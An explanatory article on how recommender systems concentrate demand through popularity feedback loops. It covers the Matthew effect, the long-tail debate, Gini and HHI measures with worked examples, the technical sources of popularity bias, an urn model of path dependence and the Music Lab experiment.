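# Popularity Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems: Long-Tail Concentration, the Matthew Effect and the Health of Markets

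## What are the long tail and the Matthew effect, and how is concentration measured?

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks items, such as products, songs, videos or posts, for each user based on past behaviour and data about the items. Online shops, streaming services and social networks use these systems because their catalogues are too large for anyone to look through. Much of the recorded behaviour involves items that were already popular, so a well-liked song has an advantage. The service recommends it, more people play it, and the next version of the software uses data that includes those extra plays. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop, and they disagree about how much it matters. A strong loop could give most of a market to a few sellers, artists or publishers largely because they became popular first.

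Two older ideas with opposite implications frame the dispute. The Matthew effect, from the sociology of science, is the tendency of an early advantage to bring further advantage. The long tail, a phrase from business journalism, refers to the many items that each have little demand. The journalist who made the phrase famous expected recommenders to send customers to those items.

### How a recommender works

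A music service makes a convenient example. Its recommender runs in a circle.

1. The service logs what its users do: which songs they play, skip, save or search for.
2. A statistical model uses the log to predict a score for each pair of user and song, for instance the probability that this user will play this song to the end.
3. The service sorts the songs by score and displays a short list, perhaps the top twenty. A song in 400th place is invisible to that user on that day.
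4. The user plays some of the twenty. Songs near the top of the list get more plays partly because they are near the top.
5. The new plays go into the log, the service retrains the model on the longer log, and the next list comes from the retrained model.

The scores in step 2 often come from collaborative filtering, which recommends to a user what people with similar histories chose, without using information about the items themselves, such as a song's tempo, language or genre. Suppose the service finds the fifty listeners whose histories overlap most with Maria's. Thirty of them have played song D, five have played song E, and Maria has played neither. The simplest collaborative filter scores D at 0.6 and E at 0.1, so D goes on her list. Larger services often use a compressed version of the same idea. The model assigns a short list of numbers to every user and another to every song, computes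 each score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and adjusts the numbers until the scores fit the logged behaviour. Either way, the method has no data on a new song without listeners, a problem called cold start.

### Merton and the Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) is about credit for discoveries. Much of its evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton took the name from the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that begins "For unto every one that hath shall be given".

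Credit is disproportionate only if the contributions were about equal, which is hard to establish. Twenty years later, Merton named two situations in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* where contributions are close to equal: joint papers, and discoveries that several people make independently. He also gave the example of the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby, who published one piece of joint work as two back-to-back articles and swapped the order of their names. Other scientists cited the article with Hubby as senior author about 310 times and the one with Lewontin as senior author about 525 times. Lewontin was the better known of the two among the population geneticists they were writing for. However, the articles were not perfectly matched, since Hubby's described a method and Lewontin's gave the results of applying it, and readers may have had more use for the results.

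Merton saw some benefit in the Matthew effect. He noted in 1968 that any one chemist reads about half of 1 per cent of the articles in chemistry journals, so a famous name may help a good paper get noticed. A defender of bestseller lists could make a similar argument about shoppers. He also did not expect the gap to grow for ever. In his 1988 essay, he wrote that advantages accumulate until countervailing processes dampen them. In a footnote to that essay, he repeated an earlier admission that he had drawn on Zuckerman's material so heavily that she should have been his co-author.

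### Anderson and the long tail

Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, argued in his October 2004 article *The Long Tail* that hits dominated entertainment largely because space was scarce. A record shop had to sell at least two copies of a CD a year to pay the rent on half an inch of shelf, so it stocked only what enough local people wanted. An online service pays almost nothing to list one more song. Rhapsody, a streaming service of the time, carried more than 735,000 tracks, and its subscribers played every one of the top 400,000 at least once a month. Anderson wrote that Amazon and Netflix used recommendations based on collaborative filtering to "drive demand down the Long Tail", and he thought niche products together could outsell the hits.

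Anderson's opening example is *Touching the Void*, a 1988 mountaineering memoir that was nearly out of print when Jon Krakauer's *Into Thin Air* became a bestseller. Some customers bought both, so Amazon's software began recommending the older book to Krakauer's readers. Sales led to more recommendations, which led to more sales, until the older book was outselling Krakauer's by more than two to one. Anderson called this a positive feedback loop. But the loop produced another hit, and a recommender can lift an obscure title to the top of the ranking while leaving the market as concentrated as before.

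Anderson claimed that more than half of Amazon's book sales came from outside its top 130,000 titles. A blog post, *What's with the Long Tail?* (2005), soon pointed out that this was an estimate stated as a fact. The estimate built on *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith, 2003), which fitted a straight line between the logarithms of sales and sales rank for a sample of books. From that line, the paper estimated that titles beyond rank 100,000 made up 39% of Amazon's sales. It also estimated that the extra variety was worth between $731 million and $1.03 billion to book buyers in 2000, at least five times what they gained from lower prices.

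Such an estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith (2009), in *A Longer Tail?*, repeated the exercise on 2008 data and found that sales fell more slowly with rank than in 2000, which suggests a fatter tail. But when they let the curve bend and included the many books with no sales in a given week, the tail's share was 36.7%, compared with 82.57% when they fitted the old straight line to the same data. They concluded that their original figure was probably too high. The 39% and the 36.7% come from different methods, so comparing them does not show that the tail shrank.

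Elberse (2008) made the best-known objection to Anderson's argument in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?*. She examined 32 million plays by Rhapsody subscribers and found that the top 10% of tracks accounted for 78% of plays and the top 1% for 32%. In American home-video sales between 2000 and 2005, the number of titles selling only a few copies in a given week almost doubled, while the number selling none quadrupled. She described the tail as getting longer and flatter, whereas Anderson had expected it to get fatter. She also found that customers of an Australian DVD rental service rated obscure films lower than popular ones, which weakens the idea that people prefer niche products and only need help finding them.

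In *Excellent HBR piece challenging the Long Tail*, Anderson (2008) accepted Elberse's numbers but defined the head as whatever the largest physical shop carries. One per cent of a million tracks is about 10,000, roughly the music stock of a Wal-Mart, so Elberse's 32% share for the top 1% left a tail of 68%. Two years earlier, the columnist Lee Gomes had similarly converted a number of Amazon titles into a percentage of the catalogue. *Lee Gomes responds to Chris Anderson* calculates that if a quarter of revenue comes from beyond the 100,000 bestsellers, then 2.7% of 3.7 million titles bring in the other three quarters.

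When a catalogue grows, the measured trend in concentration can depend on whether hits are defined as a fixed number of titles or as a percentage of them. Tan and Netessine (2013), in *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?*, used 100 million Netflix ratings as a proxy for demand from 2000 to 2005, when the number of rated films rose fourfold. With hits defined as a fixed number of titles, such as the top ten, demand fell for both the hits and the bottom titles. With hits defined as a percentage of the films that people were currently rating, demand for hits rose, and the top 20%'s share went from 86% to 90%. The terms "head" (the few most popular items), "middle" (the moderately popular ones) and "tail" (the many with little demand each) therefore have no definite meaning unless the cutoffs are specified.

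### Popularity and popularity bias

Popularity alone is not evidence that a recommender is doing anything wrong. A film may draw a large audience because it is good, cheap or well advertised, or because people enjoy watching what their friends watch. Popularity bias means recommending popular items more often than users' own preferences justify. However, *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) found no single definition in the 123 papers it reviewed. Some researchers apply the term to any lopsided data set and some to any emphasis on popular items. Others reserve it for systems that recommend popular items "even more frequently than their popularity would warrant".

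Anyone with the log can check that last version. The comparison that matters to users is the one with preferences, which the log does not contain. Suppose the log records 100 viewings of one film and 10 of another. The service may have shown each film to 1,000 people, in which case the first really is ten times as appealing. Or it may have shown the first to 1,000 people and the second to only 100, and one person in ten watched in either case. The viewing totals are the same, but in the second case the popular film owes its lead entirely to exposure, the attention an item can receive because the system shows it, weighted by how prominent its position is.

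Logging displays as well as viewings helps only partly. The service chose which 100 people would see the second film, presumably those the model expected to like it, so their response is a poor guide to what everyone else would have done. Ratings have a similar gap, because people tend to rate things they like. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the reason a record is absent is related to what one wants to measure. Merton needed matched pairs of scientists for much the same reason.

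### Measuring concentration

With so many possible cut-offs, researchers turned to measures that use the whole distribution, though Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith (2010), in *Long Tails vs. Superstars*, still found the field without consistent metrics. The usual starting point is the Lorenz curve. Line the items up from worst seller to best, and plot the share of total sales that the bottom 20% of items account for, then the bottom 40%, and so on. If every item sells equally, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the sales, the further it sags below. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. For $n$ items with sales $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_n$ and total sales $S$, it works out as

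$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_i}{nS} - \frac{n+1}{n}.$$

Suppose five items sell 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 copies. The Lorenz curve passes through 4%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 100%. The sum in the formula is 4 + 12 + 30 + 80 + 300 = 426, so the Gini coefficient is 852/500 − 1.2 = 0.504. If sales shift to 70, 15, 8, 4 and 3, it rises to 0.58. (With only five items it cannot go above 0.8. The ceiling approaches 1 as the catalogue grows.)

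The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of squared market shares. It is 0.415 for the first set of sales (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0036 + 0.0016) and 0.521 for the second. Dividing one by the HHI gives the number of equally popular items that would have the same HHI. That number drops from about 2.4 to 1.9.

The Gini coefficient and the HHI can respond differently to the same change. Adding five items that nobody buys to the first example raises the Gini from 0.504 to 0.752 but leaves the HHI at 0.415, because a share of zero adds nothing to a sum of squares. A shop's Gini can therefore rise sharply just because it lists stock that has not sold yet. Neither measure shows where in the ranking a change occurred. Moving ten sales from the top item to the runner-up in the original five-item example, which gives 50, 30, 10, 6 and 4, lowers the Gini to 0.464, though the three least popular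 items gain nothing.

Catalogue coverage is the share of all items that the recommender shows to at least one user over some period. If 200,000 tracks out of a million appear on somebody's list in a month, coverage is 20%. A track that appears once counts as much as one that appears a million times, so coverage can rise while a few tracks take a growing share of the exposure.

### Varied individuals, concentrated markets

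Everything so far concerns aggregate diversity, meaning how evenly everyone's consumption together is spread over items. Individual diversity, how varied one person's consumption is, can move the other way. Imagine four listeners, each devoted to a different artist, before and after a service starts making recommendations:

| Listener | Ten plays before | Ten plays after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 of A | 8 of A, 2 of B |
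| Ben | 10 of B | 6 of B, 4 of A |
| Chi | 10 of C | 6 of C, 4 of A |
| Dev | 10 of D | 6 of D, 4 of A |
| All four | A 10, B 10, C 10, D 10 | A 20, B 8, C 6, D 6 |

Every listener now hears two artists instead of one, but across the group the Gini coefficient has risen from 0 to 0.275 and the HHI from 0.25 to 0.335. Concentration rose because the recommender broadened everyone's taste in nearly the same direction. A user who says the service helped her discover new music and an artist who says it has taken listeners away from him may both be right.

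An item can also gain sales while losing market share. In the earlier example, five items sold 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 copies. If a good recommender doubles total sales to 200 and shifts the shares to 70%, 15%, 8%, 4% and 3%, the items sell 140, 30, 16, 8 and 6 copies, so all five sell more but only the leader gains share. Klimashevskaia and colleagues cite a field test at a North American retailer with this pattern, in which niche items sold more, popular items gained even more and aggregate diversity fell. In the example, the creator of the second item earns 50% more if she is paid per copy, but a quarter less if she is paid from a fixed pool in proportion to market share.

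## Why does a recommender favour popular items in the first place?

A recommender can favour popular items after a single round of training on an ordinary log, before any feedback loop begins. Part of this tilt is statistically justified, and the rest comes from gaps in the log and from the way developers build and test their models.

### Thin data and cold start

Suppose a service has one slot to fill and two candidates. It has shown item A 2,000 times and recorded 300 clicks, a rate of 15%. It has shown item B only 12 times and recorded 3 clicks, a rate of 25%. B looks better, but few developers would trust a rate based on 12 showings. A common precaution is to blend each item's record with a typical click rate. Here the typical rate is 10% and has the weight of 50 past showings, so every item in effect starts with 5 clicks in 50 showings:

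$$\text{A: } \frac{300+5}{2000+50} = 14.9\% \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{3+5}{12+50} = 12.9\%$$

A now outranks B. The 50 assumed showings hardly affect A's estimate, but they make up four fifths of B's.

This caution is reasonable for a single decision. An item with a true click rate of 10% gets three or more clicks in 12 showings about one time in nine. In a catalogue with 9,000 such items, each shown 12 times, about 1,000 would match or beat B's record by luck, and ranking by raw click rate would put them all above A.

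The caution does harm if the service never shows B again, because B's estimate then stays at 12.9% whatever its true click rate is. Suppose the true rate is 20%. About 25 more showings would, on average, lift B's estimate above A's, and after that every 100 showings of B would bring about five more clicks than 100 showings of A. If B's true rate is only 10%, the service loses about one click over those 25 showings. A system that always picks the item with the highest current estimate never gives B the extra showings.

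Large catalogues usually contain many items with few ratings. In *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, Smucker and Chamani (2025) started with 32 million film ratings by users of the website MovieLens. They dropped films with fewer than ten ratings, along with adult titles, television series and entries they could not identify. This cut the list from 87,585 films to 31,272 but removed less than 1% of the ratings.

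The extreme case is cold start, when an item has no record at all. The formula above would give such an item exactly 10%, which never ranks above A. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a paper on academic ebook collections, applies the term to newly acquired ebooks, which collaborative filtering cannot suggest until readers find them some other way. Cold start also affects new users. A service has no history for them, so it commonly falls back on popular items as the safest guess.

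### Blanks that count as dislikes

Most services record what people clicked but have little data on what they disliked. A model also needs examples of unwanted items, so developers commonly take them from the many items a user has never interacted with. In the original MovieLens data, for example, more than 99.8% of possible user-film pairs have no rating.

In the earlier example, two films each attract one viewer in ten, but the service showed the first to 1,000 people and the second to only 100 of them. If every blank counts as a refusal, the first film has 900 refusals, all genuine. The second has 990, but 900 of those come from people who were never shown it, so its apparent appeal drops from 10% to 1%. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct and Weight*, call such cases false negatives and warn that they can severely degrade recommendations. Popular items suffer less because more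 people have seen them, so their blanks are more often real refusals.

Smucker and Chamani's data suggest that users would like some of the films they leave unrated. They recruited 51 regular MovieLens users and asked each to judge about 670 films, nearly all of which the user had not yet rated on the site, from a poster, a plot summary and the cast list. Forty-three participants found at least one film they had never heard of and expected to rate four stars or higher. These ratings are only predictions, and several participants said they found them hard to make. Still, a model that counts missing ratings as dislikes would have trained on each of those films as a dislike.

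Even when a user sees an item and skips it, the reason is unclear, because she may have preferred something shown beside it. Researchers call this effect competition. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) treats it as a form of exposure bias, separate from the bias that arises when a service shows some items more often than others. A good song that usually appears next to hits will look worse in the log than an equally good song that usually appears next to weak ones.

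### Position bias

Position bias is the tendency of higher slots to draw clicks regardless of merit. The usual way to formalise it is to split the chance of a click into two parts:

$$P(\text{click at slot } k) = P(\text{user looks at slot } k) \times P(\text{item appeals to user}).$$

A common approximation makes the first part proportional to $k^{-\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ means that attention falls off faster. With $\beta = 1$, slot 10 gets a tenth of the attention of slot 1. Suppose two dresses would each appeal to 20 out of 100 shoppers who looked at them. If everyone looks at slot 1, the dress there gets 20 clicks per 100 visits and the dress in slot 10 gets two. A model trained on those clicks without the slot numbers will rate the first dress ten times as appealing as the second. Popular items are usually near the top already, so they get most of this undeserved credit.

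The evidence on thin data and blanks comes from a public dataset and a panel of volunteers, but there is evidence for position bias from a live system. In *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, Dzhoha, Kurennoy and colleagues changed the model that ranks the catalogue of Zalando, a large European online fashion shop. They trained it on 250 million browsing sessions with the slot number as an extra input, so that it could attribute part of each click to the slot. When ranking items for customers, they gave every item the same default slot number. They then split traffic equally between the old and new versions in an A/B test that ran for several weeks.

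With the new version, the average popularity of the top six items fell by 5.7%. The number of items that made up a tenth of all interactions rose by 3.1%, but the number that made up nine tenths rose by only 0.5%. Sales and engagement did not change significantly. So position bias caused some of the tilt towards popular items at Zalando, and customers do not seem to have missed the part that the new model removed. But the gain was modest and came mostly from spreading clicks among items that were already selling well.

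### Why popular items get long vectors

The model also adds its own bias towards popular items, and the evidence for this comes from public datasets. In the compressed form of collaborative filtering, the model represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, called a vector. It scores an item for a user by multiplying the matching entries of their vectors and adding the results. An item with a long vector (one with large numbers in it) can therefore outrank others on size alone. Suppose the first entry stands for mainstream pop and the second for jazz, though real entries seldom have such clear meanings. A jazz fan has the vector (1, 2). An obscure jazz record at (0.5, 2) scores 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 for her, and a pop hit at (6, 0) scores 6. The model ranks the hit higher even though the jazz record fits her taste much better.

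Popular items tend to end up with long vectors because of how training works. The standard method for click data, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), repeatedly takes a user $u$, an item $i$ that the user clicked and an item $j$ that the user did not, and adjusts their vectors $\mathbf{e}$ to reduce

$$-\ln \sigma(\mathbf{e}_u \cdot \mathbf{e}_i - \mathbf{e}_u \cdot \mathbf{e}_j),$$

where the dots stand for the scoring rule above and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity gets smaller as the clicked item's score pulls ahead of the other's. Each click pushes the clicked item's vector towards the vector of the user who clicked.

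Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, added up these pushes. The total for an item is proportional to its number of users multiplied by the average of those users' vectors. A song with 10,000 listeners gets a thousand times as many pushes as a song with ten. Its listeners are also so varied that their average vector is close to the average for all users, so hits all move in roughly the same direction, while a niche song moves towards the tastes of its few fans. The sum leaves out the opposite pushes an item gets when it serves as the unclicked example, so it is only a rough guide to where the vectors end up.

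Liu and colleagues checked the result on MovieLens-1M, an older set of about a million ratings. They drew a "popularity direction" from the average vector of the least popular items to the average vector of the most popular ones, using for instance the bottom and top 5%. How far an item's vector extended along that direction correlated with the item's popularity at 0.99. The definition builds in some correlation, but it doesn't force the items in between to follow popularity so closely.

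One might hope to avoid the problem with a training method that ignores length and uses only the directions of the vectors. Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering*, found that popularity gets into the lengths anyway. Developers usually add weight decay, which shrinks all vectors slightly at every training step to keep the numbers from growing too large. But each step uses only a small batch of the log. For an item with $d$ interactions, in a log of $E$ interactions with batches of size $B$, the chance of appearing in a given batch is

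$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{B}{E}\right)^{d}.$$

With batches of 1,000 interactions from a log of one million, an item with ten interactions appears in about 1% of batches and an item with 1,000 appears in about 63%. Every item's vector shrinks at every step, but only items in the batch get the update that lengthens their vectors again, so rarely clicked items end up with short vectors.

Across four public datasets, Loveland and colleagues found that vector length closely tracked popularity with moderate weight decay but hardly did so without it. Stronger decay improved accuracy on popular items and reduced it on unpopular ones. When they shrank only the vectors in the current batch, which removes the advantage of frequent items, accuracy dropped to the level of a model with no decay. So popularity helps to predict which items people will click, at least in tests on logged data, which are themselves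 biased.

### Compressed models and short lists

Compression favours popular items too. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, took the full table of predicted scores for every user and item and split it into separate patterns:

$$\hat{Y} = \sigma_1 \mathbf{p}_1\mathbf{q}_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 \mathbf{p}_2\mathbf{q}_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each pattern consists of one number per user (in $\mathbf{p}$), one number per item (in $\mathbf{q}$) and an overall strength $\sigma$, with the strongest pattern first. In an online bookshop, a weaker pattern might separate crime readers from poetry readers. The strongest pattern reflected popularity, as its item numbers had a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the items' click counts (1 means that two lists are exactly proportional). This held for three kinds of model on three datasets (MovieLens, the Chinese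 review site Douban and the Brazilian news site Globo).

One of the three was matrix factorization, the basic vector method described above. The other two were graph models, which treat the log as a network of users and items and mix each vector with those of its neighbours, so a hit with thousands of listeners feeds into thousands of users' vectors. For LightGCN, the best-known model of this kind, the similarity was between 0.988 and 0.992.

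A model with 32 numbers per vector can hold at most 32 patterns, so it keeps the strongest and loses finer distinctions. When Lin and colleagues shortened the vectors on MovieLens, the share of popular items in the recommendations rose. Models also learn popularity first, so stopping training early makes them rely on it more. Lin and colleagues' mathematical explanation assumes that popularity falls with rank according to a power law. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (2025) extends the proof to other distributions and gives the conditions under which it holds.

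The final list then turns small differences into large ones. Suppose a perfectly accurate model predicts that each of 1,000 listeners has a 31% chance of playing one ballad and a 30% chance of playing another, and there is only one slot left. The first ballad gets all 1,000 showings. The service gains about ten plays compared with showing only the second ballad, and the second artist loses about 300. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) argues that, for rankings in general, better predictions would not remove this kind of inequality because the ranking itself creates it.

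On Douban, the most popular 20% of items had 86.3% of the logged interactions. Lin and colleagues found that matrix factorization gave those items more than 99.7% of the recommendation slots, and gave the top 0.6% of all items more than 63%. These figures do not separate the tilt in the scores from the effect of the cut-off. They also describe the lists a model would produce from a public dataset, which a company might well adjust before showing them to users.

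### Tests that reward popularity

Developers usually compare models offline first. They hide part of the log, train each model on the rest and check how many of the hidden interactions appear in its recommendations. Any other recommendation counts as a miss, even a film that the user would have loved. Most hidden interactions involve popular items, for all the reasons above, so a model can score well by recommending popular items. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a systematic bias against models that find relevant but less exposed items.

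Smucker and Chamani measured the bias by testing 22 algorithms in two ways on the same 51 people. One algorithm, Popular, recommends the films with the most ratings. It ranked 11th at predicting hidden ratings of four stars or more, but 19th when the participants judged the recommended films themselves. Another algorithm ranks films by average rating, with a correction for thin data like the one in the example of A and B. It ranked well behind Popular on the hidden ratings but ahead of it on the participants' judgments. The participants were enthusiasts who had rated 1,425 films on average, but they were the same people in both tests, so their enthusiasm cannot explain the change. The four best algorithms kept their order, and the others moved by only 2.2 places on average. A test on logged data can therefore still identify a good model, but it greatly overrates an algorithm that just recommends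 popular items.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, found weaker agreement. They ranked 45 models, many in several versions, with tests on ordinary logs and then with much more complete data on what users wanted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For MovieLens, the more complete data were the judgments from Smucker and Chamani's participants. The highest τ under any test design was 0.43. For lists of ten films that users were very interested in watching, it was only 0.29, and the model that did best on the judgments came no higher than 23rd in any test on the log.

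The second dataset, KuaiRec, comes from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou and includes 1,411 users who saw almost all of 3,327 videos. Every test design gave a negative τ on this dataset, from −0.17 to −0.59, so the models that looked best on the log tended to be among the worst on the fuller data. Popularity may not be the main reason, because the data were not in time order, and models built for star ratings had to treat the fraction of a video watched as a rating, which may have hurt them on the log tests. The study did not separate these effects.

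Poor agreement matters because companies use offline tests to decide which models to trial live. A model in 23rd place would probably never get a trial, however much users might have liked it. Developers also use offline scores to tune settings such as the strength of weight decay, so a test that favours popular items can make a model favour them more without anyone intending it.

Researchers often narrow the field further by removing items with few interactions before testing, as Smucker and Chamani did. They point out that participants could not have judged any of the more than 56,000 films removed. A model that could find good films among them would have received no credit for doing so.

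## How does the feedback loop turn a small lead into a large one?

A recommender leans towards popular items even before the feedback loop begins. Once it starts, a popular item's lead might grow until nothing else sells, level off above where it started, or fade as customers follow their own tastes. A model with only two products can produce all three outcomes.

### Two urns

In *Recommender Systems and their Impact on Sales Diversity*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2007) imagined a shop that sells two products, W and B, to a long line of customers with the same tastes. Without a recommendation, each customer would choose W with probability $p$. Each sale has four steps.

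1. The customer draws a ball from the first urn, which contains white and black balls in the proportions $p$ and $1-p$. The colour is the product she would choose by herself.
2. The recommender suggests a product based on the second urn, which contains one ball for every past sale, plus one white and one black ball to start with.
3. With probability $r$ she buys the recommended product. Otherwise she sticks with her own choice.
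4. The shop adds a ball of the colour she bought to the second urn, and the next customer arrives.

A collaborative filter recommends whatever is popular among similar customers, so the recommender in the model nearly always suggests the current leader. If $x$ is W's share of the second urn, the chance that the recommender suggests W is

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x-1/2)}}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve, and $s$ sets how steep it is. With $s = 50$, the chance is 0.5 at an even split, 0.92 when W has 55% of the urn and more than 0.99 when W has 60%. A customer can end up with W by ignoring the recommendation and preferring W, or by accepting a recommendation of W. The probability that the next sale is W is therefore

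$$f(x) = p(1-r) + r\,g(x).$$

Suppose that 70% of customers would choose W on their own and half accept the recommendation, so $f(x) = 0.35 + 0.5\,g(x)$. The first customer arrives when the urn is evenly split and buys W with probability 0.60. If she does, W's share becomes two thirds and the second customer buys W with probability 0.85. If she buys B instead, W's share becomes one third and the second customer buys W with probability 0.35. The second customer has the same tastes either way, but the first purchase changes her probability of buying W by 50 percentage points.

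### Where the shares settle

After $n$ sales the second urn contains $n+2$ balls, and the next sale changes W's share by $(f(x)-x)/(n+3)$ on average. The share tends to rise when $f(x) > x$ and to fall when $f(x) < x$.

| W's share now | Chance that the next sale is W | W's share tends to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35 | rise |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | fall |
| 0.46 | 0.41 | fall |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | rise |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | rise |
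| 0.90 | 0.85 | fall |

The share has no tendency to move where $f(x) = x$, which happens at 0.35, 0.48 and 0.85. The point at 0.48 is unstable. If a few extra sales of B push W's share down to 0.46, the recommender mostly suggests B and the share falls further, towards 0.35. If a few extra sales of W push it up to 0.50, it rises towards 0.85. At 0.35 and 0.85, the share drifts back after a small push in either direction. A 1980 urn theorem by Hill, Lane and Sudderth guarantees that the share settles at one of these two stable points.

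Early luck matters so much because of the divisor $n+3$. The first sale moves W's share by a sixth, and the thousandth moves it by less than a thousandth. Once the log is long, an unusual run of purchases can hardly shift the share. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the final result depends on the order of early events even when tastes never change.

Fleder and Hosanagar simulated 1,000 markets with 5,000 purchases each. W's share ended near 0.85 in 74% of them and near 0.35 in 26%. These frequencies can be approximated by hand using a slightly simpler recommender, which always suggests the leader and picks at random in a tie. Once W is one sale ahead, each sale extends its lead with probability 0.85 and shrinks it with probability 0.15, so the chance that B ever catches up is 0.15/0.85, or 18%. Once B is one sale ahead, W catches up with probability 0.35/0.65, or 54%. Combining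 these with the 60:40 odds in W's favor at each tie gives W the permanent lead 73% of the time, close to the simulated 74%.

With two products, the Gini coefficient is the leader's share minus one half. Without recommendations it would be 0.20. It is 0.35 in the markets where W wins and 0.15 in those where B wins, for an average of about 0.30. Concentration therefore rises on average but falls in the roughly one quarter of markets where B wins. The fall doesn't help customers, since 70% of them prefer W but B ends up with 65% of sales.

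W's average share across the simulated markets is about 0.72, barely above the 0.70 it would have had without a recommender, but no single market has a share close to that average. Fleder and Hosanagar concluded that sales data from one firm could mislead, because a firm has only one history and the same recommender could have produced the opposite one. Measuring the net effect from sales data would take many firms using the same recommender.

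Both of the model's results depend on how many people accept recommendations. If only a fifth do, $f(x)$ never drops below 0.56, so B cannot keep a lead and W's share always settles at 0.76. Early luck has no lasting effect, although W still sells more than it would on tastes alone. If everyone accepts, $f(x)$ equals $g(x)$ and one product ends up with practically all the sales.

Fleder and Hosanagar found that the average Gini rises for almost every combination of $p$ and $r$. The exceptions combine very strong preferences with a very influential recommender. In these cases, nearly everyone would have bought the same product without the recommender, so the market starts out about as concentrated as it can be, and the recommender occasionally shifts sales toward another product.

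### Fifty products

Fleder and Hosanagar then replaced the urns with working recommenders. They placed 50 products and 50 consumers at random on a two-dimensional map, where a shorter distance means a better match. In each round, every consumer bought one product, usually a close one. After 100 rounds without recommendations, they switched a recommender on for another 100. They repeated this on 1,000 maps for each of two recommender designs.

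The first design, a basic collaborative filter, raised the average Gini coefficient from 0.533 to 0.782. The second discounted popular products, on the theory that people already know about them, by dividing each product's sales among similar consumers by its sales to everyone. Industry experts had told Fleder and Hosanagar that such discounts were common. This design still raised the average Gini, to 0.567, though it lowered concentration on 17% of the maps. Fleder and Hosanagar attribute the rise mainly to both filters treating a product that someone has not bought as one she dislikes.

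The size of these effects depends on how persuasive the simulated recommendations were. A recommendation added 15 to a product's utility score, which in this choice model multiplies its odds against any other product by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million. On the map, that made up for a product being about 4.5 times as far from the consumer's ideal as its rival. Fleder and Hosanagar chose 15 so that a mediocre match, once recommended, became about as likely a purchase as the best one. They reported that the effect shrinks as the boost gets weaker, so the direction of the result is more informative than the size of the jump, 0.249.

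*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, the later journal version, shows that recommenders can also make individuals' choices more varied while making the market more concentrated, as in the earlier four-listener example.

### Music Lab

A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether another product would have won with different early luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, solved this problem by running the same market many times. They built a website called Music Lab that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors who listened to a song had to rate it and could then download it. Each of the 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, took part in one of two experiments.

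In each experiment, the site randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, which saw only the names of bands and songs. It assigned the others to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, which the site sorted by downloads in the eight worlds.

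*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, in both experiments. The Gini coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second, where it was 0.19 for the independent group. In the first experiment, a visitor to one of the worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to an average one. Sorting the songs by downloads in the second experiment changed these chances to almost 50% and 5%. Because sorting also put the most popular song in the top position, the second experiment combines the influence of download counts with ordinary position bias.

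The hits also differed between worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. This difference was larger than the one between random halves of the independent group. It was about 50% larger when the site sorted the songs than when it didn't, although that increase fell just short of statistical significance.

Quality, which Salganik and colleagues measured by a song's share of downloads in the independent group, still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. A song's average rank across the eight worlds was very similar in the two experiments, with a correlation of 0.93. So, as in the urn model, the average over many histories follows people's tastes fairly closely, but any one history may not.

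Music Lab tested the effect of visible popularity without a recommender. Everyone in a world could choose from the same 48 songs with the same counts, and the site made no predictions about individual taste. *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025) nevertheless calls the site "a simplified recommender system" and says its songs were advertised on the landing page at the start, though all of them began with equal standing. The sorted list resembles a bestseller chart, and a recommender that shows everyone the most popular items would work much the same way. For personalised recommendations, Music Lab is evidence about only one part of the loop, people's tendency to pick what others have picked.

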